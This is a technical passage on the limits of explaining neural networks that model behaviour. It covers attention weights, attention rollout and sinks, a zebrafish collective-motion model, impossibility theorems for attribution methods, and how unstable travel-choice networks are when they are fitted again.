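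Interpreting attention weights is safer when researchers also intervene on the network. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) trained a small network on a memory task designed for people, though not on records of their answers. In the network's second layer, 70.2% of the attention weight fell on the item the task required it to retrieve. The study also replaced signals between particular parts of the network to trace which connections produced the answer, so its explanation of the mechanism did not depend on attention weights alone.

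### When a weight equals a sensitivity

The Jacobian of an attention layer shows how weights relate to the slopes of the previous section. Suppose an input x(j) that describes one neighbour changes slightly. Each term in the average is a weight times a value, so the product rule gives two parts:

dh/dx(j) = α(j) × dv(j)/dx(j) + sum of v(m) × dα(m)/dx(j) over all m

Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, distinguish a value path from a weight path. On the value path, the neighbour's value changes while the weights stay fixed. On the weight path, the neighbour's score changes and softmax redistributes weight among all elements.

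The weight path simplifies. As with choice probabilities, α(j) rises at the rate α(j) × (1 − α(j)) when its score s(j) rises, and every other weight α(m) falls at the rate α(m) × α(j). Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives α(j) × v(j) − α(j) × h. The whole derivative is therefore

dh/dx(j) = α(j) × dv(j)/dx(j) + α(j) × (v(j) − h) × ds(j)/dx(j)

Extra weight on an element raises the output only if that element's value is above the average. Suppose that each additional metre a second of closing speed adds 2 to a neighbour's score, with distance accounting for the rest of the score. The sensitivities to closing speed are then:

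| | Weight | Value path | Weight path | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alongside | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.59) × 2 = −0.88 | 0.02 |
| Runner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × (5 − 0.59) × 2 = +0.88 | 0.98 |

The output hardly responds to the person with nine tenths of the weight.

If the scores stay fixed, an element's weight equals the sensitivity of h to that element's value. The weight equals the sensitivity to an input only if the value changes one for one with that input and the weight path is zero. The weight path is zero if the input does not affect the score, if the element's value equals the average, or if the element has all the weight, because the average is then its own value. If a weight is exactly zero, the element's value and key have no local effect through that layer, but softmax produces an exact zero only where a mask blocks an element.

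The pedestrian's own inputs also change the query, and so every score at once. If the pedestrian speeds up, for instance, the entire map may change. This effect adds the sum of α(m) × (v(m) − h) × ds(m)/dx, which no single attention weight measures. All these formulas cover only the output of one layer, which later layers can amplify, cancel or leave unused.

### Combining heads and layers

Most networks with attention are transformers, which stack many attention layers. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called *heads*, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by another table of weights and adds the result to its own input through a *residual connection*. A small network then processes each element separately. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen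 and Strümke, 2025) describes this structure in full. A transformer with ten layers of eight heads produces 80 attention maps for one prediction, so an analyst who wants a single map has to combine them.

The usual first step is to average the heads. This treats them as equally important, although one may have large values and another may have almost no effect on the output.

Layers are harder to combine because each one mixes information between items. After one layer, the "person alongside" item may consist mostly of information about the runner. Suppose 0.3 of its content came from its own input and 0.7 from the runner's, while the runner's item kept only its own. If the next layer gives these items weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its map shows most attention on the person alongside. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the routes from each input gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the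 person alongside and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76 for the runner.

This is *attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed together with a second method, *attention flow*. To allow for residual connections, rollout averages each layer's table of weights A with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It then multiplies the tables from the last layer back to the first:

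R = Â(L) × … × Â(2) × Â(1), where Â = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

The correction matters because residual connections carry information that attention weights don't capture. Hankemeier and Schilling trained a network to forecast road traffic over 12 time steps from the previous 12. Without a residual connection, each step gave much of its attention weight to itself. Adding the connection made the map diffuse and reduced the error at the longest horizon from 4.63 to 3.99, since each step's own information now had another path through the network. Rollout only assumes that half the information travels through attention and half through the residual connection.

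Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from each input to the output. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in the example the person alongside gets 0.3 and the runner gets 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. These scores need not add up to one. The computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of elements, which is why *AtMan* (2023) rules the method out for large language models.

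Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that decided whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They hid each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The attention weights in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow had almost no advantage in a model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for the weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

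Rollout also omits the values, the normalisation steps and the small networks between attention layers, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) note in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. They also point out that multiplying many tables whose rows add up to one can make all the rows nearly identical, so that every element seems to draw on the same sources. In transformers that predicted people's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, this convergence grew stronger with depth. Biccari and colleagues decline to treat rollout as an attribution because the multiplication alone can produce this convergence, which is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything.

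Rollout does not depend on which output the analyst wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so a travel model would have the same map for driving as for taking the train. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both rollout and flow favour the earliest elements when a mask hides later ones. In a model of someone's trips, the first trip of the day could look important only because every later trip can attend to it.

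*Gradient-weighted attention* does depend on the output. Eggen and colleagues use a version that multiplies each weight by the derivative of the chosen option's logit with respect to that weight, sets negative derivatives to zero, and averages over heads and layers. If h were the logit in the pedestrian example, the derivative with respect to each weight would be the corresponding value, and the products, 0.09 and 0.5, would equal the two contributions. In a deeper network, the method assumes that the logit responds roughly linearly to the weights. Discarding negative derivatives also hides whatever counts against an option, which might be what matters most to a commuter.

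### Elements that attract weight for other reasons

Attention weights must add up to one even when none of the elements is useful. Many trained transformers put the surplus on a few elements with little relevant content, known as *attention sinks*. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks are typically the first element of a text, punctuation-like separators, or patches of image background. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a network from mixing its elements too much.

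A sink can dominate an attention map but barely affect the answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten models that answer questions about photographs. They counted an image region as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an equal share of the weight. In four of the models, at the layer where sinks were strongest, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the weight on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. They drew so much weight because their keys pointed in the same direction as the key of a sink in the text. When the researchers gave that key to eight random regions, those regions received more than 91% of the weight on the image.

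Zhang and colleagues then removed this component from the sinks' keys. This changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, but it changed the maps substantially. The region with the most weight was never on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 16% to 72% of the images afterwards, depending on the model.

However, deleting sinks can sometimes do harm. In the Gemma-4 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the value of the first element in Llama tends to point in the opposite direction to the other values, which cancels the combined effect of many small weights. Shrinking that value towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that a sink can carry information about the whole input. *A Mechanistic Account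 of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks have no single mechanism and notes reports of architectures with almost no sinks. Most of this evidence comes from models of language and images, so researchers would have to check for sinks in each behavioural model. They could start with a bright patch of sky in a driving model's map, or a heavy weight on the first trip in a travel diary.

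### Zebrafish: attention designed to be read

The clearest example of attention weights with a definite meaning comes from research on animals. For *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019) filmed groups of 60, 80 and 100 young fish in nine ten-minute videos and tracked every individual. Their network uses a fish's 25 nearest neighbours to predict whether that fish will have turned right or left one second later.

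It has two modules. The first, Π, takes six numbers, describing the fish's own speed and sideways acceleration and one neighbour's position and velocity. It outputs a single number, the logit for turning right on the evidence of that neighbour alone. The second, W, takes the two speeds and the neighbour's position, and outputs a positive number that says how much the neighbour counts. The prediction is a weighted average:

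z = sum of Π(i) × W(i) over all neighbours i / (sum of W(j) over all neighbours j)

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Heras and colleagues also built mirror symmetry into the model, so moving a neighbour from the left side to the right reverses the sign of Π but leaves W the same.

These restrictions reduced accuracy only slightly. For turns between 20 and 160 degrees, the network predicted the correct side about 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a less restricted network that was hard to interpret and 60% for a model that ignored the neighbours. As a control, the researchers shifted each fish's track in time so that the neighbours' movements no longer matched. Accuracy fell to 70.3% and most of the structure in both modules disappeared, but a tendency to turn the opposite way from neighbours some distance behind remained. The researchers attribute this tendency to the walls of the tank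 rather than to the fish responding to each other.

The researchers then tested the method on simulated fish whose rules they knew. Each fish turned away from any neighbour in an inner zone. If that zone was empty, it aligned with neighbours in a middle zone and moved towards those in an outer one. The network recovered the three zones, including when the researchers enlarged the inner zone, moved or stretched the middle one, or added a blind angle. It also gave neighbours in the inner zone several times more weight, which was correct because the simulated fish ignored all other neighbours when that zone was occupied.

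To count the neighbours that matter, Heras and colleagues used the normalised weights ω(i) = W(i) / (sum of W(j)):

N = exp(−sum of ω(i) × ln ω(i))

With 25 equal weights, N is 25, and with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4. In simulations where fish responded to at most 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 or 23 neighbours, N matched the true average each time. For this test, the network also received each neighbour's rank by distance.

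In the real groups of 100, N averaged 16.6, and a smaller set of especially important neighbours averaged 4.8. Both numbers could change within a second. Weights were higher for neighbours that were close, fast, to the front or side, or on a collision course. Slow neighbours attracted or repelled a fish depending on their distance. At high speeds, fish mainly aligned with each other, with some repulsion at close range.

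Several design choices make these weights easier to interpret than those of a typical transformer. There is only one layer and one head, so each weight belongs to one identifiable neighbour. Each value is a single number on the scale of the final logit, so weight times value is that neighbour's exact contribution to the prediction. Each module has few enough inputs that researchers can plot it as a whole instead of inspecting one map at a time. However, moving a neighbour changes both Π and W, so a weight does not measure how sensitive the prediction is to that neighbour. The design also assumes that the focal fish interacts with its neighbours in pairs, and the slightly higher accuracy of the less restricted network suggests that this is not quite true. The researchers did not intervene on real fish, so the claim that a fish takes a weighted average of its neighbours remains an inference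 from how well the model fits.

AgentNet, the network in Ha and Jeong's *Unraveling hidden interactions in complex systems with deep learning* (2021), replaces softmax with a function that sets each weight between 0 and 1 independently, so all the weights can be low when no neighbour matters. It also gives each neighbour a separate weight for every variable it might affect, such as sideways and forward velocity. The weights matched the true interaction strengths in three kinds of simulation. For a flock of more than 1,800 chimney swifts, the interaction range inferred from the weights agreed with earlier studies of bird behaviour.

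## What can be proved about the limits of these explanations

Tests like those on simulated fish cover only the rules that researchers chose to simulate, whereas a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. A theorem can therefore show that an explanation will not settle a question, however carefully an analyst computes the explanation. The proofs below work by finding two cases that match in one respect and differ in another, such as two networks with the same attributions but opposite responses to a toll. How much a theorem matters for a behavioural model depends on whether the model meets the assumptions and on what the analyst wants to know.

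### The same probabilities with different utility gradients

A constant added to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does a quantity that varies with the input, as long as it is the same for every option. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this fact to show that utility gradients can change arbitrarily while a network's predictions stay the same. They assume only that the network ends in softmax. Let g be any differentiable function of the input. Adding g to each utility multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^g, which cancels:

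e^(V(i) + g) / (sum of e^(V(k) + g) over all options k) = e^V(i) / (sum of e^V(k) over all options k)

The probabilities, the training penalty and the derivatives of both stay the same, but the gradient of every utility changes by the gradient of g.

In the commuter's model, let g be 0.3 × car cost. The utilities become:

V(car) = 1 + 0.1 × car cost − 0.05 × car minutes

V(transit) = 0.3 × car cost − 0.2 × transit cost − 0.05 × transit minutes

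For the $10 car trip, both utilities rise from −2 to 1, so the odds are still even. The quantities that an analyst might report are:

| | Original model | After adding 0.3 × car cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of V(car) per dollar of car cost | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Slope of V(transit) per dollar of car cost | 0 | +0.3 |
| Slope of V(car) − V(transit) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Slope of P(car) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Value of time from the slopes of V(car) | $15 an hour | −$30 an hour |
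| Value of time from the slopes of P(car) | $15 an hour | $15 an hour |

The two models make the same prediction for every possible trip, but someone who looked only at the car's utility in the second model would conclude that commuters like paying more to drive.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did the same to an image classifier. They changed every logit by adding ten times the total activity at the top left position of the network's last pooling layer, then made heat maps with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. In the maps computed from logits, the highlighted area moved to the top left corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. The maps computed from probabilities did not change. More training would not repair the altered network, because the added term does not affect the training loss.

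Choice modellers have long known this fact as the rule that choices identify only differences in utility. They deal with it by imposing restrictions in advance. The commuter's formula gives transit no constant, so the car's constant of 1 measures a preference for the car over transit. The formula also leaves the car's cost out of transit's utility, and without this restriction the coefficient of −0.2 would have no definite meaning. A deep network that feeds every input into every utility has no such restriction. Some networks compute each option's utility only from its own cost and time and from facts about the traveller. In those networks, a shift common to all options can depend only on the traveller, so it can change the gradient for income but not the gradients for cost and time.

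In practice, this means differentiating probabilities or the difference between two utilities. Using the utility difference also avoids the flattening from softmax, but with more than two options the analyst has to say which two they are comparing. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead of logits in tests that delete parts of an input to see how the output changes.

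None of this counts against a claim that another dollar lowers the probability of driving by 0.05, or shows that ordinary training produces large shifts. The logit gradients of image classifiers often look orderly, which Srinivas and Fleuret find puzzling given how freely the gradients could vary. They suggest that logits also carry information about which inputs are typical of each class. In their experiments on small photographs, training the logits to describe typical inputs better made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations, and training them to do so worse had the opposite effect. If the same happens in travel models, the gradient of the car's utility may partly describe the trips that drivers usually make rather than what leads people to drive.

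Probability slopes have a weaker problem, which is that two models can make almost the same predictions and still have very different slopes. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000 × car cost) to the car's utility changes the probability of driving by at most 0.00025, but it changes the slope of the utility by as much as 1 in either direction, which is five times the original slope. An analyst who compares predictions at $10 and $11 would barely notice the added term.

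### Attributions and local questions

Compared with a free trip, the $10 cost of driving contributes −0.38 to the commuter's probability of driving. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, it is unsafe to conclude from such a result that a one-dollar toll would reduce driving a little further. Completeness has its usual meaning, and if the baseline is a set of inputs, the prediction is averaged over them. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both.

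Three models in which only the car's cost varies show the difficulty. Model A is the commuter's usual model, and B and C are alternatives that a flexible network could represent:

| Car cost | P(car), model A | P(car), model B | P(car), model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| $10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $11 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Contribution of cost at $10 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

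The last row must be the same for all three models because completeness depends only on their predictions at $0 and $10. But a one-dollar toll lowers the probability of driving in model A, raises it in model B and has no effect in model C. The DeepLogit study found a real example of a local reversal like model B's, with positive fare elasticities just above the minimum fare.

The theorem turns this example into a general statement. An analyst wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of a model within some distance of the actual input, using only the attribution. The proof needs two assumptions:

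- The input can vary around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest within that range, joined to straight lines outside it. Reasonably large networks of the kind described earlier, which replace negative totals with zero, meet this condition.

The proof constructs a model with the desired behaviour near the actual input and a straight section farther away. Adjusting the slope of that section changes the prediction at the baseline and, by completeness, the attribution, which can be set to any required value. Linearity allows the proof to do this for one input at a time. Two models with opposite local behaviour can therefore receive the same attribution. Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat them alike, so if it identifies the first correctly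 with probability p, it identifies the second correctly with probability at most 1 − p, and it does no better than guessing at telling them apart. The same construction can also give different attributions to models that behave identically near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials in which Shapley values near zero were taken to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. A choice modeller who drops a variable because its Shapley value is near zero makes the same inference. If the probability of driving were 0.50 for a free trip, rose to 0.75 at $5 and fell back to 0.50 at $10, the Shapley value of cost at $10, relative to a free trip, would be zero, although each further dollar would lower the probability by 0.05.

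This theorem is about what an analyst can infer from attributions that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misstate it. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), describes it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Shapley values have both.

It is also a worst-case result over a class of models, so it does not imply that attributions mislead for every trained network. Knowing more about the model can help. For example, if a choice modeller has built a network so that a higher cost can never raise the probability of driving, model B is impossible and the sign of the toll's effect is known in advance. The −0.38 still correctly describes how the prediction for this trip differs from the prediction for a free one.

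Restricting attention to simple models does not always help. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves of the form ax^n − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. For suitable baselines with an average of zero, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign from the slope in more than a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, varied one input at a time around its actual value, and compared the networks' outputs with what each explanation implied. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which are not complete and so fall outside the theorem, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images.

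Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can reliably show whether a model is sensitive to an input if the range of interest is small enough, which follows from the definition of a derivative. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly. Suppose a planner asks whether the probability of driving ever moves by at least 0.01 as a toll rises from zero to $2. If the probability cannot change faster than 0.1 per dollar, running the model at 10-cent intervals, which takes twenty extra runs, is enough to detect any such movement. Every toll in the range is within 5 cents of a run, so a movement of 0.01 anywhere would show up as at least 0.005 at the nearest run.

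The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, ten inputs can each change by 5%, and the analyst wants to detect a 1% change in the output. About 20,000 random runs would detect it over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is feasible for most travel models, but searching all the pixels of a camera image this way is hopeless. The method also requires a limit on how steep the model can be, because otherwise the runs could miss a narrow spike between them.

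### Ranking inputs that move together

Instead of asking about a toll, an analyst may want a ranking: does cost or time matter more to the model? Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties if different training runs order a pair of inputs in opposite ways:

- It is faithful, so an input with a larger attribution in a given model always ranks higher for that model.
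- It is stable, so the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete, so it puts one input of every pair above the other.

"Complete" here means ranking every pair, not that the attributions add up to a difference in predictions. Each attribution is an overall score for an input, such as the average size of its Shapley values across many people, rather than a signed contribution to one prediction.

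The proof takes a few lines, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with Lean, a proof-checking program. Suppose cost has the larger attribution in one model and time has the larger attribution in another. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say cost. If the ranking is also stable, it must put cost first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

The earlier records in which every car trip cost exactly 50 cents a minute provide such a pair. The formulas 1 − 0.3 × cost and 1 − 0.15 × minutes fit those records equally well. Both give a trip of $15 and 30 minutes a value 1.5 lower than a trip of $10 and 20 minutes. In the first formula the whole difference comes from cost, and in the second it comes from time. The correct ranking of cost and time therefore depends on the formula, and no single ranking describes both.

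The result therefore requires that training can produce both orderings. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the Rashomon property, a name that refers to many different models being about equally good. They show that it holds when two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the pattern of the data unchanged. If a model relies more on one of the two, swapping the inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the other. If training has no built-in preference between them, each ordering is equally likely, and any fixed ranking will disagree with half of the models.

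Caraker and colleagues' proof does not support their further claim that any positive correlation between two inputs is enough. The proof assumes that swapping two columns of the data would swap their roles in the trained model, but this makes each input equally likely to rank higher only if the swapped data look like the original data. Their own analysis of loans from the company Lending Club is a counterexample. A borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but the ranking of the two never changed between training runs, because age was about three times as important. Cost and driving time are usually correlated too, but the theorem does not apply to them if one clearly matters more in every trained model. It is a greater concern for near-duplicates, such as a route's length in miles and its driving time without traffic.

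A way out is to give up on ranking every pair. Caraker and colleagues train many models with different random starting points, average the attributions, and report a tie when the remaining difference is too small to trust. For two inputs, let Δ be the average difference between their attributions and σ the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. To keep the chance of a reversed order at about 5%, the number of models M should be at least:

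M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

If the average difference is half as large as the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth as large, 271 are needed. For interchangeable inputs Δ is zero, so no number of models is enough and a tie is the right answer. An analyst can still report the total importance of the tied inputs as a group.

An explanation averaged over several models may not describe any one of them. Averaged over the two formulas, cost and time each contribute −0.75 to the $15 trip, although neither formula uses both. If the planner's forecasts come from the formula with cost alone, these equal contributions describe that model poorly. They are useful as a warning that the records do not separate cost from time, but they give no forecast for the toll, on which the two formulas disagree. If every training run produces the same formula, averaging cannot give even that warning.

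The theorem does not limit other kinds of explanation, such as a statement about how one trained model responds to a toll. Caraker and colleagues also found that the ranking of words by attention weight changed when they retrained a language model, but they do not claim that their theorem formally covers attention.

### Different attention weights with the same output

An attention layer returns a weighted average, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose three people are approaching a pedestrian at 1, 2 and 3 metres a second, and the layer averages these speeds. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first attention map highlights the person approaching at 2 metres a second, while the second highlights the other two. Every later layer receives the same number in both cases, so the network makes the same prediction.

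Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that this must happen in an attention head if there are enough elements. Let n be the number of elements and d the length of each value. To leave the output unchanged, a change in the weights must satisfy d equations, one for each number in the output. The weights must also still add up to one, which is another equation. With n weights to adjust and d + 1 equations, there is always room for a change if

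n > d + 1

The new weights also cannot be negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough change keeps them all positive, and there are infinitely many such changes. In the example, n is 3 and d is 1, and adding any small multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights leaves the output the same.

The theorem shows that alternative weights exist, but they don't always look very different. If the first person has a weight of 0.98 and the others have 0.01 each, any weights with the same output must give the first person between 0.97 and 0.985, so the map would highlight the same person in every case. The alternatives can differ a lot when weight is spread over many elements.

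Whether a behavioural model meets the condition depends mainly on how many elements it attends to. In the language model BERT, each head uses values of 64 numbers, so the theorem applies to texts of 66 elements or more. A driving model with heads of that size and several hundred image regions would also meet the condition. A model that attends to five travel modes would not, and the head's output would normally determine its weights. The weights could still be ambiguous if, for example, two elements had identical values, because weight could then be moved from one to the other without changing the output.

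The condition also leaves out how the network computes its weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the length of the keys matters too. Short keys limit the score tables a head can produce, so the head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights.

One proposed remedy is to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues call the remainder *effective attention*. In BERT, it was identical to ordinary attention for short texts but diverged from it as texts grew longer. Ordinary attention peaked in the middle layers on the marker that separates sentences, but effective attention did not, which suggests that much of the weight on that marker had no effect on the output.

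Effective attention weights can be hard to interpret as shares, because they may be negative and need not add up to one. For the three approaching people, both sets of attention weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which is proportional to the speeds 1, 2 and 3. When each value is a single number, effective attention is always the values multiplied by a constant, so it contains no information about the people beyond their values and the output.

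In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose a version of the attention weights that always adds up to one. They argue that an explanation should support statements such as "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different", which fail when other weights give the same output. For the approaching people, their method turns both sets of weights into one third each. The new weights can be negative, although Naim and Asher state that they cannot. For example, the method turns weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 into about −0.09, 0.33 and 0.76.

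All of these results concern a single output. An analyst who can run the network on many inputs has much more evidence, because weights that give the same output in one scene will usually give different outputs once people's speeds change. In the zebrafish model, with 25 neighbours and one number per neighbour, a single scene leaves the weights largely undetermined. But the network uses the same weighting function in every scene, and in tests on simulated fish that function showed the correct zones of interaction.

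Recent theorems show how far the behaviour of simplified networks determines their attention parameters. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that heads with different scoring rules cannot reproduce one another's outputs on all inputs, even if the analyst sees only one number of output. The proof merges heads with the same scoring rule because their attention weights are identical. For deeper stacks of attention layers, *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) shows that many combinations of query and key matrices produce the same scores, but that under certain conditions the network's full behaviour determines the combined query-key matrix that turns inputs into scores in each layer.

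These theorems are about recovering a network's internal rules from its outputs, which an analyst can obtain for any input. But records of human behaviour cover only the situations people actually faced, so the theorems do not remove non-identification.

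## What happens when the same choices are fitted again

The theorems show that networks with similar predictions can have very different slopes, but not how often ordinary training produces such networks. Researchers can find out by training the same network many times on the same data, as Wang, Wang and Zhao did with the 8,418 choices among five travel modes in their Singapore study.

They used 60% of the choices for training, 20% for selecting settings and 20% for the final analysis. They tried 100 random combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the strength of the penalties on large weights. The most accurate combination had five hidden layers. They then trained that network another 100 times with the same data and settings, so the runs differed only because of randomness in training, mainly in the starting weights. For comparison, they fitted a logit model, which gives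 the same result every time because its training loss has a single minimum.

### One hundred networks from one survey

Wang, Wang and Zhao tested how each network's predictions depended on price by varying the cost of driving while keeping every other input at its average. Three of the runs predicted 60.2%, 59.5% and 58.6% of the held-out choices correctly. With 1,684 test choices, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 percentage points, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one run to another. But the runs' demand curves differ greatly. In the first, the probability of driving falls from 96.6% to 7.8% as the cost rises from $7 to $9. In the third, it rises sharply once driving costs more than $25.

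A planner who had trained only the first network might conclude that a $2 charge would almost empty the roads. The curve falls by an average of 44 percentage points per dollar over that range, so it must be at least that steep somewhere. But the paper reports a maximum slope of only about 6.5 points per dollar. It attributes the gap to the difference between point and interval elasticities, which cannot be the reason. A difference in units seems more likely.

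The elasticities vary just as much. A 1% increase in walking time lowers the probability of walking by 5.3% on average, but the standard deviation across the 100 runs is 6.9. If the runs followed a bell curve, about 22% of them would have a positive elasticity, meaning that a longer walk made walking more popular. The elasticity of driving with respect to its cost has a mean of −1.9 and a standard deviation of 5.0, so about 35% of runs would be positive under the same assumption. Part of this spread may come from the formula, since an elasticity divides by the predicted probability and becomes very large when a person's probability of choosing an option is close to zero.

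Values of time also vary widely across the runs, and some are negative. The more reassuring median of about $27 an hour comes from a single run, and even in that run a sizeable share of people have a negative value of time, which implies they would pay for a longer trip. Wang, Wang and Zhao consider the median plausible because earlier research put the value of time between 21% and 254% of the hourly wage. With the average US wage, which is an odd benchmark for travellers in Singapore, that range is $5.70 to $70 an hour, so a model could be quite wrong and still pass this test.

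The predicted market shares are much steadier:

| Mode | Networks, mean of 100 runs | Standard deviation across runs | Logit | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9.0% | 1.3 | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Public transit | 23.4% | 2.1 | 23.1% | 23.9% |
| Ride hailing | 10.2% | 1.2 | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| Driving | 46.9% | 1.8 | 68.6% | 44.5% |
| Self-driving car | 10.5% | 1.3 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

Training itself largely explains this. The last layer adds a constant to each option's utility, and the derivative of the average penalty with respect to that constant is

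average predicted P(k) − observed share of option k

Training pushes this derivative towards zero, so any well-trained run should roughly reproduce the shares in its training data, whatever it has learned about cost. Accurate shares are therefore not evidence that the slopes are right.

The same rule applies to a logit model with such constants, so its 68.6% for driving is surprising. Perhaps the model lacked these constants, or perhaps the table counts each person's most likely mode instead of adding up probabilities. Either way, the figure is weak evidence that networks predict market shares better than a well-specified logit model.

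### Three sources of disagreement

Wang, Wang and Zhao separate three causes, the first of which is the choice of settings. Among the networks fitted with 100 random combinations of settings, some had completely flat demand curves, and the average predicted share for driving was 80.4%. Selecting the settings that predict best on held-out data removes most of these failures.

The second cause, called model non-identification, is instability between training runs. A network's training penalty has many low points, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. The 100 runs with fixed settings isolate this effect and also show that many different demand curves fit the data about equally well.

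The third is local irregularity, meaning sudden jumps and slopes of the wrong sign. Training rewards good predictions for the recorded trips but does not directly limit how the curve behaves between them. The third run's strange rise begins above $25, where there were few recorded trips to correct it.

The second and third causes overlap, because the runs can give different results where the data contain few trips. None of the experiments measures sampling error, the variation that would come from surveying different people. All 100 networks were trained on the same respondents, so the standard deviation of 6.9 reflects variation in the training procedure and, unlike the standard error in a regression table, leaves out sampling error.

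Networks look better in simulations, where researchers know the true choice probabilities. In the companion study, Wang, Wang and colleagues define *interpretation loss* as the average squared difference between the true and estimated probabilities. Networks had a lower loss than a two-option logit model in most scenarios, except when the modeller already knew the right formula and had fewer than about 10,000 observations. The Singapore networks were trained on only 5,050 observations. Interpretation loss also compares probabilities rather than slopes, so it can be low even when the estimated curve has the wrong slope in many places.

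### What an average over runs describes

Wang, Wang and Zhao recommend averaging over runs or over people. The average of their 100 demand curves falls most steeply between about $5 and $20, and it rises only slightly at prices above $25. Averaging over runs helps because errors that differ between runs partly cancel. If a reading has standard deviation σ across independent runs, the mean of M runs has standard deviation σ / √M. For the walking elasticity this is 6.9 / √100 = 0.69, so another 100 runs would probably give a similar mean. Averaging over people helps in much the same way, as long as the irregularities affect different people in different directions.

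Averaging the runs does not remove errors that they share. When driving costs more than $20, the average curve for public transit falls as driving becomes more expensive, although people who give up driving should be more likely to take transit. Adding more runs would only estimate this doubtful pattern more precisely.

The average curve is also a model, usually called an *ensemble*. If a planner forecasts with it, its slope faithfully describes the model behind the forecast. But it may not resemble any single run. Suppose that in each run the probability of driving drops from 0.9 to 0.1 within a $2 range, and that the position of the drop varies evenly between $5 and $20 across runs. The average declines gradually, by roughly 0.05 per dollar, because the drop occurs at different prices in different runs. A reader could easily mistake this gradual decline for a finding that people respond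 gradually to price.

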